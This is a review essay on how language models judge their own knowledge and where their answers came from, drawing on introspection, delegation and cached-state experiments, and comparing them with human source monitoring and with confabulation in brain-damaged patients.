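In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) extended this experiment by looking inside the open-weight model Qwen3-32B for a shared cause of its choices and reports. Early in training, its choices followed the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later, these correlations reached 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to report. They then taught both versions about new characters and measured which components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The overlap averaged 0.34 in versions that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others, where 1 is complete overlap.

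Reports that share a mechanism with the behaviour they describe are better evidence than reports that happen to be right. However, all the accurate versions had received more training beforehand, which might have increased the overlap for other reasons. A shared mechanism also doesn't show that the model represents its preferences as its own.

### Acting on confidence without reporting it

Animals can't describe their confidence, so researchers let them skip difficult trials and check whether they skip the ones they would get wrong. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted this method to language models. In its "delegate game", a model could answer each question itself or delegate it to a teammate whose record it had seen. A model that can judge its own knowledge should delegate the questions it finds hard.

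Ackerman controlled for question length, topic and other visible signs of difficulty. Many models were still more likely to keep questions they had answered correctly in an earlier test, but the correlation was weak, at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Decisions to keep or delegate correlated somewhat better with the model's earlier uncertainty, measured from its token probabilities, reaching almost 0.5 for the best model. Models also misused visible cues; several, for example, delegated more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

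In the "second chance game", the model saw a question it had answered before, but not its answer. It was told that the answer had been wrong and had to give a different one. To succeed, it had to work out what it would have said. For comparison, Ackerman ran a neutral version in which he told the model its answer had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but the increase was at best about half what it should have been. For three OpenAI models, random guessing, choosing implausible options and adding noise could not explain the result on either question set.

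These games don't rely on a model's fluent descriptions of itself, but they still don't show that it has second-order representations. An internal correlate of uncertainty could directly make "delegate" more likely, as in the threshold rule. In the second chance game, a model could pick the option it ranks second without representing the first as its own earlier answer. Ackerman also notes that some models may have learned in training which kinds of question they answer well. Research on animals met similar objections, and according to Singh and colleagues, it progressed only when researchers combined behavioural evidence with brain recordings.

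### Self-knowledge by inference

Some philosophers think self-knowledge does not require an inner monitor. Peter Carruthers defends a version of a weaker, inferential view, in which people learn about their own minds largely as they learn about other people's, by interpreting evidence. Alex Byrne argues that people often answer questions about their beliefs by thinking about the world. To find out whether they believe it will rain, they consider whether it will rain. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of self-knowledge is easier to achieve, and direct their criticism at claims about the stronger kind.

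On the inferential view, a model can count as monitoring itself if it predicts its answer by working it out internally, or if it bases its confidence on a familiar name or, as Yax and colleagues found, on the consistency of its output. These methods need no separate faculty for inspecting activations, but they must be accurate enough to be useful. Claude's account of how it adds also looks like an inference, drawn from how people usually add, but it is wrong. On this view, a model's statements about itself have no special authority and need to be checked against its behaviour.

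A signal that meets only the weaker standard may be enough to reduce fabrication. A developer can set a confidence threshold below which the model searches or abstains, whether or not the model represents its own ignorance. But the signal may stop working when the cue it usually relies on becomes misleading. A true representation of missing knowledge should work more broadly, across names, dates and unfamiliar kinds of questions.

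The stronger standard might also exclude much of the human feeling of knowing, because the ratings in Koriat's letter-string experiments gave little sign that participants had access to anything beyond the letters that came to mind.

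## Source monitoring: telling where an answer came from

Monitoring one's own knowledge includes judging both whether an answer is likely to be right and where it came from. The source can matter just as much, since a date copied from a contract deserves more trust than one that merely came to mind. Psychologists use the term "source monitoring" for judging where information came from. One part of it, reality monitoring, separates what people perceived from what they thought or imagined.

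### Memories without labels

According to the standard account of source monitoring, set out by Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) in *Source Monitoring*, a memory carries no label recording its source. People infer the source from what the memory contains, including sensory detail, the time and place, emotions, and traces of their own thinking. For example, someone who remembers hearing a news story but not seeing it may attribute it to the radio (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017, *Monitoring what is real*).

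Memories of real events usually have more sensory detail than memories of imagined ones, and fewer traces of the effort of imagining, though some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. Garrison and colleagues tested the role of sensory detail with 45 adults, who either perceived the second word of a familiar pair, such as "Laurel and Hardy", or had to supply it. People were worse at identifying the words they had supplied when the experiment presented words through headphones than when it presented them on a screen, presumably because inner speech resembles a heard word more than a printed one.

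Most source judgments are quick, but people can also reason about whether a memory is plausible. Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* describes someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that day. Accuracy can also depend on how someone asks about the source. In *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*, Earhart and Roberts (2014) found that children aged 4 to 6 were more accurate when an interviewer asked them to consider two possible sources together than when the interviewer asked about each in turn.

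Plausibility can also mislead. In *Source memory for advertisements*, Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020) showed 122 students 80 statements about invented brands. Half were believable, such as a claim that some glucose tablets had done well in a comparative test, and the rest were not, such as a claim that only one brand of cornflakes made breakfast irresistible. Each statement appeared under a randomly chosen label, either "Advertisement" or the name of an independent testing institute.

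After a ten-minute distraction, the students had largely forgotten the labels and guessed from the content, so they were more likely to attribute a statement to advertising if it was hard to believe. The labels had also lost much of their effect on belief. On a scale from −3 to 3, students had at first rated believable statements 0.71 points higher when they came from the institute, but in the later test the gap was 0.27. Guessing this way works better outside the laboratory, where advertisers make more of the dubious claims.

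Source amnesia is remembering a fact but not where, when or how one learned it. Mild source amnesia is normal. Few people, for example, could say where they learned that Paris is the capital of France. According to *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance*, people seem to form most of their beliefs without recording a source, and often work one out afterwards. Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues (1994) discuss evidence that ageing may affect memory for sources more than other kinds of memory. People with frontal lobe damage may recall a fact they learned minutes earlier in an experiment but claim to have read it somewhere. Johnson and Mitchell count confabulation among the most severe failures of source monitoring.

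### Three questions about a model's answer

When a user asks a language model where an answer came from, the question can mean three things:

| Question | Example | Where a record might exist |
|---|---|---|
| Which training text did the fact come from? | An encyclopedia or a forum post | In the weights, if anywhere |
| Did the answer come from the prompt or the weights? | A figure that appears in an attached report and was also in the training data | In the model's activations while it answered |
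| Did the model or the user say it? | A budget mentioned twenty messages ago | In the text of the conversation |

Identifying who said something should be the easiest kind of source monitoring for a model. Unlike human memories, which may carry no labels, a chat conversation has markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. As long as the whole conversation fits in the model's input, the model can in principle look up who said what.

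The text does not record whether an answer came from the prompt or the weights. A model has even less evidence about which training text a fact came from, because the weights keep no clear record of sources. Most of a model's knowledge therefore resembles that of a person with source amnesia, who remembers a fact but not where they learned it.

### Whose word was it?

A model that confuses its own statements with the user's may treat its own mistake as something the user told it. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested six open-weight models for this confusion (four versions of Google's Gemma 3, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4), with a word-pair task like the one Garrison and colleagues used. On some trials the model saw both words of a pair and copied the second, and on others it saw only the first and made up the second. It then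 had to judge whether the second word was "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own).

When the models judged each word straight after writing it, they identified 100% of their own words, but most of them leaned towards answering "internal", which raises that score. In one version of the test, Gemma 3 12B identified all its own words but only 47.9% of the user's, and claimed the rest as its own. Llama 3.3 70B made no errors in that version.

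Many errors on supplied words began when a model failed to copy them. In another version, Gemma 3 12B replaced 63.2% of the supplied words. When a model has written a different word from the one it received, "internal" is arguably a reasonable answer. Most of the models were usually right about supplied words they had copied correctly.

In a second experiment, the models completed 10 or 20 pairs before being asked about sources. They then saw only the first word of each pair and judged where the second had come from. In half of the runs, they received feedback after each answer. The table gives averages across the six models. The words were split evenly between the two kinds, so the last column is the overall share of correct judgments, and guessing would give 50%.

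| Condition | Own words identified | Supplied words identified | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |
| Both conditions | 47.6% | 66.4% | 57.0% |

The advantage for supplied words mostly reflects a bias toward answering "external". Without feedback, one version of Gemma 3 27B called all of its own words "external" in 376 of 400 runs. A model that always gives that answer will identify every supplied word correctly without distinguishing them from its own. Ranjan and colleagues measured the ability to distinguish them with d′, which this bias does not affect, and found that it was close to zero for most models without feedback. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with a d′ of 2.01 after 10 pairs.

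Feedback removed the preference for "external" on average but did not improve overall accuracy. It also made the models worse at copying supplied words. Its effects on individual models varied widely:

- Llama 3.3 70B's d′ rose to 2.28 after 10 pairs, but its confidence became misleading. The AUROC for separating its right judgments from its wrong ones was 0.34, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Part of the reason is that its confidence differed between the two kinds of word.
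- Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell to −0.95. It was now more likely to answer "internal" for the user's words than for its own. A score that far below zero means that the model still had information about the source but used it the wrong way round.

Across all the models, confidence in the delayed test was almost unrelated to accuracy. On a six-point scale, average confidence differed by only 0.001 points between right and wrong judgments.

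The earlier pairs were part of the same conversation, so the models did not need to remember them as a person would. Their poor results therefore suggest that they failed to look up or use information in the conversation. But the experiment used the software's default limit on input length, and if a conversation exceeded it, the software may have cut off some of the early pairs and left the model to guess. Llama 3.3 70B's much better results suggest that this did not happen to every model, but the experiment should be repeated with a longer limit.

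People make a similar error in these tasks. Garrison and colleagues found that people more often claimed to have perceived a word they had imagined than the reverse. One explanation is that people expect to remember producing a word, so when they don't, they attribute it to someone else. We don't know whether anything similar explains the models' preference for "external."

### Document or memory

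*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) considers three ways a model might decide what to reply when asked whether it took an answer from a document or from its own knowledge. The model might reread the document, check the answer against its own knowledge, or use information left over from answering.

As a model processes each token, it stores lists of numbers in a key-value cache, which it can use when processing later tokens. The numbers stored for a word depend on everything that came before it, so "Paris" is stored differently after a document about France than after one about snow. Researchers can change parts of the cache without changing the text of the model's answer.

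Afendulev and colleagues used simple facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and the painters of famous works, and four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from the OLMo and Qwen3 families. Each model read a one-sentence document and a question. Its instructions were to follow the document if it was relevant, even if it was wrong, and otherwise to use its own knowledge. After answering, the model had to name the source as "context" (the document) or "knowledge". For a question about the capital of France, the expected results were:

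| Content of the document | Answer | Reported source |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Paris | Context |
| Tokyo is the capital of France | Tokyo | Context |
| Ottawa is the capital of Canada | Paris | Knowledge |
| A sentence about melting snow | Paris | Knowledge |

The researchers kept only the runs that matched these expectations. They then made their changes after the model had answered but before it read the question about the source.

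First, the researchers changed the document after the model had answered. When a model had read that Tokyo was the capital of France and answered "Tokyo", they deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with one about another country. The model still reported "context" every time. In the reverse test, a model answered "Paris" from its own knowledge, and the researchers then inserted a document saying that Paris was the capital. The model still reported "knowledge" every time. Because the models could quote the replacement documents when asked, their unchanged reports suggest that they were not simply rereading the document to decide on the source.

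Next, the researchers left the document alone and changed the cached state of the question and answer. They took two runs in which the model answered "Paris", one with a document that supported the answer and one without, and copied this state from one run into the other. In all four models and in both directions, the reported source changed to match the run the state came from in 100% of cases. Copying between runs with the same kind of document never changed the report. Since the question, the answer and the receiving run's document stayed the same, neither the document nor a check of the answer against the model's knowledge could fully explain the report.

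The effect was nearly as strong with paragraphs from Wikipedia. Between 97.2% and 100% of reports followed the copied state, and at least 98.4% of "context" reports stayed the same when the document changed.

In the two smaller models, the researchers also looked for the part of the cached state that the reports depended on. For each layer, they calculated a direction from the average difference between runs with supporting documents and runs with irrelevant ones. Copying only the part of the state along these directions changed 97.9% of reports in OLMo and 100% in Qwen3. Copying everything except that part changed 1.1% and 0%.

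Pushing the state along these directions while the model was answering could change the answer. For example, a model told to trust a document about Tokyo might answer "Paris" instead. This happened in 71% of OLMo's runs and 51% of Qwen3's. However, *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that such steering does not show that an unmodified model uses the same directions to choose between its sources.

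These experiments show that answering leaves a trace in the model that causes its later report about the source. The report therefore depends on an internal state, as privileged access requires, but this doesn't establish that such reports are accurate. The experiments included only runs in which the model had already given the expected report, and they used only one wording of the source question. The instructions also told the model when to use the document, so anyone who read the document could have predicted the report.

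It is also unclear whether the trace records that the model used the document or only that a relevant document was available. In the case where the document correctly gives Paris as the capital, the expected report was "context", but the model could have answered from memory, and no one checked which source it had used.

### Answers that only look grounded

The same uncertainty affects many commercial products. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt so that the model can base its answer on them. If the model was also trained on those documents, it may instead recall the answer from its weights. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that a recalled answer can look just as faithful to the document as one taken from it. Checking the answer against the document would not show which source the model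 used. A user might learn of the problem only after the document changes and the model keeps giving the old answer.

Yu and colleagues looked for an internal sign that a model had seen a document before. They gave nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen short passages from Wikipedia, half of which they classed as part of the training data. They recorded each model's activations with and without the passage in the prompt, and trained a classifier on the difference. The classifier separated the two groups of passages with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.95. Methods based on the probability of the text reached at most 0.60, and comparing what the model wrote with and without the passage did little better than chance.

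The classifier does not detect whether an answer came from memory. A model that saw a document in training may recall its contents or read them from the prompt. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify the source of any particular answer.

There is also reason to doubt that the classifier detects exposure in training. The "seen" passages came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after February 2018. These models all came out in 2024, so their training data probably included many of the later passages too. The classifier may have partly learned to tell older text from newer. Matching the two groups by topic barely changed the results, but it would not remove a difference in age. The method also worked on a set of books but did no better than chance on another collection of Wikipedia text, a failure that Yu and colleagues attribute to how that collection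 was built.

Even a reliable test would show only whether a model had probably seen a given passage. This would only partly answer which training text a fact came from, because a user who asks that usually has no passage to test.

### Which human cues have a counterpart

Models that process only text have no close equivalent of sensory detail, because supplied and generated words both reach them as tokens. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that supplied words had an advantage after a delay because they carry richer perceptual and contextual features, as the source-monitoring framework would predict. A simpler explanation is that the models preferred to answer "external." Exact wording might substitute for sensory detail, because a model can copy a long passage from its prompt but seldom recalls a passage verbatim from training. None of these experiments tested whether models use this cue.

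In a conversation, the order of the messages and the markers showing who wrote them are the counterparts of time and place. Ranjan and colleagues' results suggest that models can have this information and still fail to use it. A fact learned in training has no such information attached unless it regularly appeared with the fact in the training text, as when many pages credit a statistic to the same agency.

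The cached state that Afendulev and colleagues found is the best candidate for a trace of the model's own thinking. It forms while the model answers and affects what the model later reports. Directions calculated from facts about capitals and languages also worked for painters and inventors, so in this respect the state is more like a label than anything in the human framework. But it exists only within a single conversation, so it cannot help a model identify where it learned something in training.

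A model can always judge which sources are plausible, and for facts learned in training, plausibility may be the only cue left. The model can guess what kind of publication usually contains a certain fact, much as Bell and colleagues' students guessed which claims came from advertisements. That guess will often be roughly right, but if the user wants an exact reference, the same process can produce a convincing citation to a paper that doesn't exist.

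## Confabulation after brain damage and the theories that explain it

People who can't remember something usually know that they can't. But after certain kinds of brain damage, some people describe events that never happened and believe what they are saying. Neurologists call these false memories confabulations. Experiments give only limited support to the popular explanation that patients make up answers to cover gaps in their memory.

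### Two patients

*The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) describes a 58-year-old woman who lost much of her memory after a brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, burst. She did not think she was in a hospital, and once walked into another patient's room saying it was her living room. She left a test session to watch her children, who she said were playing on the terrace. One morning she packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because she believed her little boy had not been fed. Her children were all adults, and she got upset when anyone told her so.

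*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes C, a 61-year-old man with Korsakoff syndrome. C was in a London hospital in the early 2000s, but thought he was 42 and the year was 1976. He said he hadn't seen his brother for a long time because his brother had emigrated, but his brother actually visited every week. Many of his false statements had once been true. For example, he said he had worked as an aircraft technician the previous year, which was about 30 years out of date.

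Most confabulations are plausible enough that a stranger would believe them. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) describes a patient waiting for a brain scan who told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a sick friend. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that the patient had problems too and sent him for a scan. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing. In one study the paper cites, less than 5% of confabulations were bizarre or implausible.

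Common causes of confabulation include Korsakoff syndrome, head injury, inflammation of the brain, dementia and a burst aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery, which lies beneath the front of the brain. According to Kopelman, the most dramatic confabulations, which patients produce without prompting, usually subside between nine months and three years after they begin, and sometimes sooner.

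### Four types

*Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) distinguishes four types of confabulation. *Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012) reports tests for all four in 29 patients with severe amnesia, although not every patient took every test.

| Type | What the patient does | Patients affected |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | Adds more than four false words when recalling a word list | 9 of 27 |
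| Momentary confabulations | Gives false answers to questions about the past, the present or general knowledge | 19 of 19 |
| Behaviourally spontaneous confabulation | Acts on false beliefs and is confused about the time, place or situation | 10 of 29 |
| Fantastic confabulations | Tells stories that defy common sense | 1 of 29 |

The only patient with fantastic confabulations, a 34-year-old man whose heart had stopped, said that armed soldiers had landed in his garden by helicopter to kill him because he was a spy. The patients who acted on their beliefs mostly tried to do ordinary things. Five repeatedly tried to leave for work, and one woman prepared for dinner guests.

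Some types of confabulation can occur without others, so they are not simply milder and more severe forms of the same problem. The woman with the suitcase added no false words in her memory test. Another patient of Schnider and colleagues, a 42-year-old woman with a head injury, added 37 but never confabulated in conversation. Nahum and colleagues also found that such intrusions were largely unrelated to the other types. Behaviourally spontaneous confabulation does overlap with the momentary type, since patients who have it also give false answers to questions. A theory that explains one type well may therefore not explain another.

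Intrusions may partly result from trying harder to remember. In the 1996 study, patients who added more false words also tended to recall more correct ones after a delay (a correlation of 0.76). Schnider and colleagues suggest that these patients searched their damaged memory more widely and retrieved more of both. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the patients may also have had a lower threshold for answering. But the correlation was only 0.09 in the larger 2012 study, so the pattern may not be general.

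### Do patients want to fill the gaps?

In 1901, the psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer described patients who seemed to invent answers out of embarrassment at having forgotten. This gap-filling hypothesis became so widely accepted that the American Psychiatric Association's 1994 diagnostic manual included it in its definition of confabulation. But doctors doubted it from early on. Schnider (2003) notes that some patients told elaborate stories that went well beyond what they needed to hide a lapse.

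Patients can seem to be covering up what they don't know. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, describes Henry, who said he had been married for four months when it had been 30 years. When asked how he could already have four children, he said falsely that they were adopted. The paper calls the first answer primary confabulation and the second, which defends an earlier claim, secondary confabulation. Henry's answers filled gaps in what he knew, but this does not show that he gave them in order to fill those gaps. He may have said what seemed most likely to him.

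If patients have a general urge to fill gaps, they should also answer questions nobody could know the answer to. Schnider and colleagues mixed 15 questions about real people, places and words with 15 about invented ones, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "Where is Premont?" Anyone who answered a question about an invented person, place or word had to be making something up.

| Group | People tested | Average number of invented questions answered | Median | Range |
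|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 12 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0–3 |
| Patients who acted on their confabulations | 5 | 3.2 | 1 | 0–8 |
| Other amnesic patients | 10 | 1.1 | 0 | 0–6 |

The differences were not statistically reliable, but the groups were so small that a real difference could easily have been missed. Two of the five patients who acted on their confabulations answered more invented questions than any healthy person did. The two who answered none provide clearer evidence. One of them had added 26 false words in his memory test and had asked to use a doctor's telephone to arrange a deer hunt for that afternoon, so he plainly confabulated, but he showed no general urge to answer.

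An earlier study put more pressure on patients to answer. As Schnider and colleagues describe it, Mercer and colleagues (1977) asked patients very hard questions and noted which ones they said they couldn't answer. In a later session, the examiner claimed that the patient had answered these questions but that the answers hadn't been written down because the examiner forgot. Patients who confabulated more were no more likely to supply an answer.

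Gianfranco Dalla Barba's confabulation questionnaire, which many later studies have used, includes questions to which the normal response is "I don't know". Examples are "Who was the President of Mexico in 1975?" and "What did you do on March 13, 1985?" Dalla Barba and La Corte report that patients who confabulate about their own lives generally say they don't know the answers to these questions, though their review gives no rates. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, 19 patients gave an average of 6.8 false answers on the whole questionnaire. False answers to the "I don't know" questions were so rare that the researchers did not analyse them separately.

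Kopelman's results are less clear-cut. The table gives the scores of C, an earlier confabulating patient called AB, and the people Kopelman compared them with for false answers to "I don't know" questions.

| Person | About one's own life | About general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| C (confabulating) | 5 | 1 |
| AB (confabulating) | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| Patient with frontal damage, classed as not confabulating | 5 | 2 |
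| Two healthy people (average) | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Both confabulating patients gave more false answers than healthy people about their own lives, but fewer about general knowledge. A general urge to fill gaps would have led to more false answers on both topics. The frontal patient's score also shows that people can give false answers of this kind even when doctors don't recognise them as confabulating.

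No one is embarrassed not to know about Princess Lolita or Mexican presidents, so a patient might admit such gaps freely but still be ashamed of not knowing what happened yesterday. These tests are therefore strong evidence against a general urge to fill gaps, but not against a narrower version of Bonhoeffer's idea, in which patients fill the gaps that embarrass them. The woman with the suitcase is a problem for that version. When asked to recall a list of words she had just learned, she was usually astonished to hear that there had been a list. She could have hidden this lapse by inventing a few words, but she did not. Embarrassment also can't easily explain why patients act on false beliefs when nobody has asked them anything.

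Nahum and colleagues found some evidence for gap-filling. Patients who answered more of the invented questions also gave more false answers on Dalla Barba's questionnaire (a correlation of 0.69). Schnider's laboratory had produced much of the evidence against the hypothesis, but largely because of this study, he now accepts that gap-filling seems to explain some momentary confabulations. He still finds no link between gap-filling and the false beliefs that patients act on.

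Even this concession rests on little evidence. Only 15 patients took both tests, and 11 of them answered none of the invented questions. The fantastic confabulator had the highest score on both. Without him, the correlation in the scores that Nahum and colleagues published is only about 0.30. The researchers also acknowledge that an answer to an invented question is itself a confabulation. The result might therefore show only that people who confabulate on one questionnaire tend to do so on another.

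### Failures of search and checking

According to other theories, patients confabulate because they can't control how they search their memory or check what they find. In the simplest version, confabulation results from amnesia combined with poor executive function, the abilities people use to plan, switch between tasks and suppress unsuitable responses. Damage to the frontal lobes often impairs these abilities.

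Nahum and colleagues found that a test of mental flexibility was the best single predictor of momentary confabulations, apart from answers to the invented questions. Patients first joined numbers in order, then alternated between numbers and letters. The extra time they needed for the second task accounted for 70% of the variation in false answers on the questionnaire.

But "executive function" covers so many abilities that the theory doesn't specify which failure would produce a false memory. Dalla Barba and La Corte also cite evidence that confabulation and executive problems can each occur without the other. Schnider adds that patients who act on their confabulations do about as well on executive tests as other patients with equally severe amnesia. This was true of most tests in the 2012 study, although alternating between numbers and letters slowed those patients more than the others.

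Morris Moscovitch, Asaf Gilboa and their colleagues in Toronto have a more specific theory, in which remembering a particular event often takes a deliberate search followed by a check on whether the result makes sense. They call this strategic retrieval. If it fails, a patient accepts the first idea that comes to mind. The check has two stages. An early, unconscious stage produces a "feeling of rightness", an immediate sense that the retrieved memory is the one the person wanted. A slower, conscious stage tests the memory against other knowledge. Unlike the feeling of knowing, the feeling of rightness concerns something already retrieved.

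The best evidence for this theory is that confabulation can extend beyond a patient's own life. Nahum and colleagues describe two studies by the Toronto group. In one, confabulating patients gave more false details than other people when asked to recall personal experiences and historical events connected with a cue word. In the other, they made more errors when retelling fairy tales and Bible stories. A patient doesn't need to place Cinderella in his own past to tell her story, so a fault in the sense of time would not explain these errors.

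Other studies of frontal damage also suggest that the search can fail when the memories remain. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) describes one in which researchers recorded 16 events in patients' lives and later asked the patients about them. Patients with frontal damage recalled slightly fewer events than healthy people and didn't use strategies to put them in order, but they could describe the events they recalled in as much detail as healthy people could. Patients with damage to the inner temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus, recalled fewer events and much less about each.

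Dalla Barba and La Corte object that theories of this kind turn the frontal lobe into a little person who inspects memories and already knows which are true. This is a fair objection to any theory that doesn't explain how the checking works. It is less serious if the early check relies on cues, such as how quickly or vividly a memory comes to mind. A person can use such cues without independent access to the truth, as Koriat argued about the feeling of knowing.

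The source-monitoring framework suggests that the faulty check is the one that separates real events from imagined ones. The main problem for this account is that Marcia Johnson and colleagues found that a confabulating patient did no worse on tests of source memory than patients with frontal damage who did not confabulate. Poor source monitoring may contribute to confabulation, and so may the inaccurate feelings of knowing that Shimamura and Squire found in Korsakoff patients, but something else must also go wrong.

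### Reality filtering

Schnider's theory concerns patients who act on their confabulations. He argues that the brain normally checks whether a memory relates to the present before the person becomes aware of its content. He calls this check orbitofrontal reality filtering, after the part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes. If it fails, an old memory or habit feels like a current duty. The woman with the suitcase had once had a little boy to feed, and on this account she mistook that past duty for a present one.

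His test is a memory task that people take twice. In the 1996 version, they saw 120 pictures one at a time, 40 of them repeats, and had to say whether each had already appeared in that run. An hour later they did a second run, which included pictures from the first, and had to identify only repeats within the second run. People can do the first run by judging whether a picture looks familiar, but this isn't enough in the second, where a picture may look familiar only because it appeared an hour ago.

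The score measures how much worse false alarms become from one run to the next:

confusion = (false alarms ÷ correct detections in run 2) − (false alarms ÷ correct detections in run 1)

Suppose a patient correctly detects 36 repeats with 4 false alarms in the first run, and 34 repeats with 20 false alarms in the second. The score is 20/34 − 4/36, or about 0.48. Dividing by correct detections adjusts for patients who say "yes" to almost everything.

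All five tested patients who had acted on their confabulations scored higher than every other amnesic patient and every healthy person. They recognised repeats in the first run at least as well as the other amnesic patients did, so weaker memory did not explain the result. The 2012 study found a similar difference, with average scores of 0.52 for patients who acted on their confabulations and 0.18 for the others. Schnider also reports that as individual patients improved on the task, they stopped confabulating and regained their sense of where they were.

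These patients also fail to learn when something they expect doesn't happen. Nahum and colleagues repeatedly showed patients the same two faces and asked which would have a black disc on its nose. The disc usually stayed on the same face but occasionally switched to the other. After a switch, patients who acted on their confabulations chose the old face again 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the other patients. Schnider links this to a retired psychiatrist who kept leaving therapy sessions to see her patients and went on expecting them even though she never found any. He suggests that the brain uses the same signal to register that an expected event hasn't happened and that a memory doesn't belong to the present.

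In healthy people, electrical recordings show a distinct response 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture that is familiar only from the earlier run. Dalla Barba and La Corte doubt that anyone could so quickly verify a memory such as having dinner at a restaurant last night. They also question whether a task lasting about an hour can explain confusion about events decades apart. This second objection is harder to answer than the first, which may misread the theory. The proposed filter checks only whether a memory relates to the present, and a slower process could still check its details.

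Schnider acknowledges other limits. The task may not predict confusion well in groups of patients who share a cause but differ in the severity of their amnesia. Most people with damage in the relevant area never develop lasting confusion about reality, and nobody knows why some do. The theory also isn't meant to explain every confabulation, and only a fairly small proportion of patients with the momentary type have a faulty filter.

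### Habits mistaken for events

Dalla Barba explains confabulation as a disorder of "temporal consciousness", a person's experience of having a past, a present and a future. Confabulating patients make similar mistakes about all three. A patient who has been in hospital for weeks may say he went to work yesterday, and may also think he is at work now or plan to go tomorrow.

According to Dalla Barba and La Corte, confabulating patients can no longer retrieve their memories of particular events, so they use knowledge of things they did repeatedly and experience it as the memory of a single occasion. The strongest evidence is an experiment by Serra and colleagues in which people studied some items once and others four times. Confabulating patients tended to judge that they had seen the repeated items only once, a mistake that other amnesic patients did not make.

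Dalla Barba and La Corte think that temporal consciousness depends on the hippocampus, so a patient can confabulate only if at least part of one hippocampus still works. The theory therefore predicts that complete destruction of both hippocampi should cause amnesia without confabulation. Schnider says that even extensive hippocampal damage does not protect against confabulation. Dalla Barba and La Corte reply that none of the reported patients had provably lost the whole structure. A single well-documented case of confabulation after complete destruction could count heavily against the theory, but such damage is rare.

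Habits also can't explain the man who invented a sick friend, since he was not describing a routine. Dalla Barba and La Corte suggest that when no habit fits, the damaged system supplies the best available explanation of the patient's situation. This makes the theory more flexible but harder to test. The theory doesn't easily explain the errors in fairy tales either, since these involve no personal past, although Dalla Barba and La Corte allow that damage elsewhere can distort general knowledge before it reaches the hippocampus.

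### Wishful memories

Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues also explain confabulation by motive, but focus on what patients say. They argue that confabulations tend to be pleasant, portraying patients as healthier or more successful than they now are, because amnesia allows wishes to influence which memories a person recalls and accepts. Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, cite two sets of supporting findings. Fotopoulou's group observed a positive slant in confabulations, and Alkathiri and colleagues found one in the false memories of confabulating patients during memory tests.

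Some confabulations are unpleasant. One patient in the 2012 study believed that he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, although both regularly visited him in hospital. A positive slant could also arise without wishful thinking. Most patients were healthier and more independent before their injury, so if they mistake old habits for current events, their false memories will tend to show a better situation than their real one.

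Liverani and colleagues tested whether positive emotion affects the reality filter. Nineteen healthy people did the repeated picture task with a mix of pleasant and neutral photographs. They were slightly slower and less accurate with the pleasant ones in both runs, but the electrical response associated with reality filtering was equally strong for both kinds. This is weak evidence against Fotopoulou's theory, because seeing a pleasant landscape is very different from wishing to be back at work. The task also demanded little of these people's filters, since in the second run they correctly rejected more than 96% of the pictures that had not yet appeared in that run.

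The case that motive causes the underlying failure is weak. Patients confabulate without a general tendency to fill gaps, and those who act on false beliefs differ from other amnesic patients on picture and face tasks in which they have nothing to hide or wish for. Motive more plausibly affects what patients say after the failure occurs. Schnider suggests that a desire to fill gaps may influence the content of false ideas and perhaps the tendency to talk about them, and Dalla Barba and La Corte accept that wishes influence some confabulations. How often this happens is unknown.

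### Training patients to check their memories

If confabulation results from a failure to select or check memories, training might reduce it. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017) reports on such training with 20 patients in Granada, Spain. All had confabulated for at least three months without improving, and all acted on their false beliefs.

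Ten patients had nine treatment sessions over three weeks. In each session they studied 12 items, such as words, news stories and photographs of themselves, and tried to recall them immediately and again after ten minutes. The therapist then went through every answer and showed the items again, so that the patient could see each error. The therapist also told patients to think before answering and to give no answer rather than guess. The other ten patients waited three weeks without treatment. Both groups took the same memory tests, with different items and no feedback, at the start and end of the three weeks.

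| Average number of responses | Treated: before | Treated: after | Waiting: before | Waiting: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
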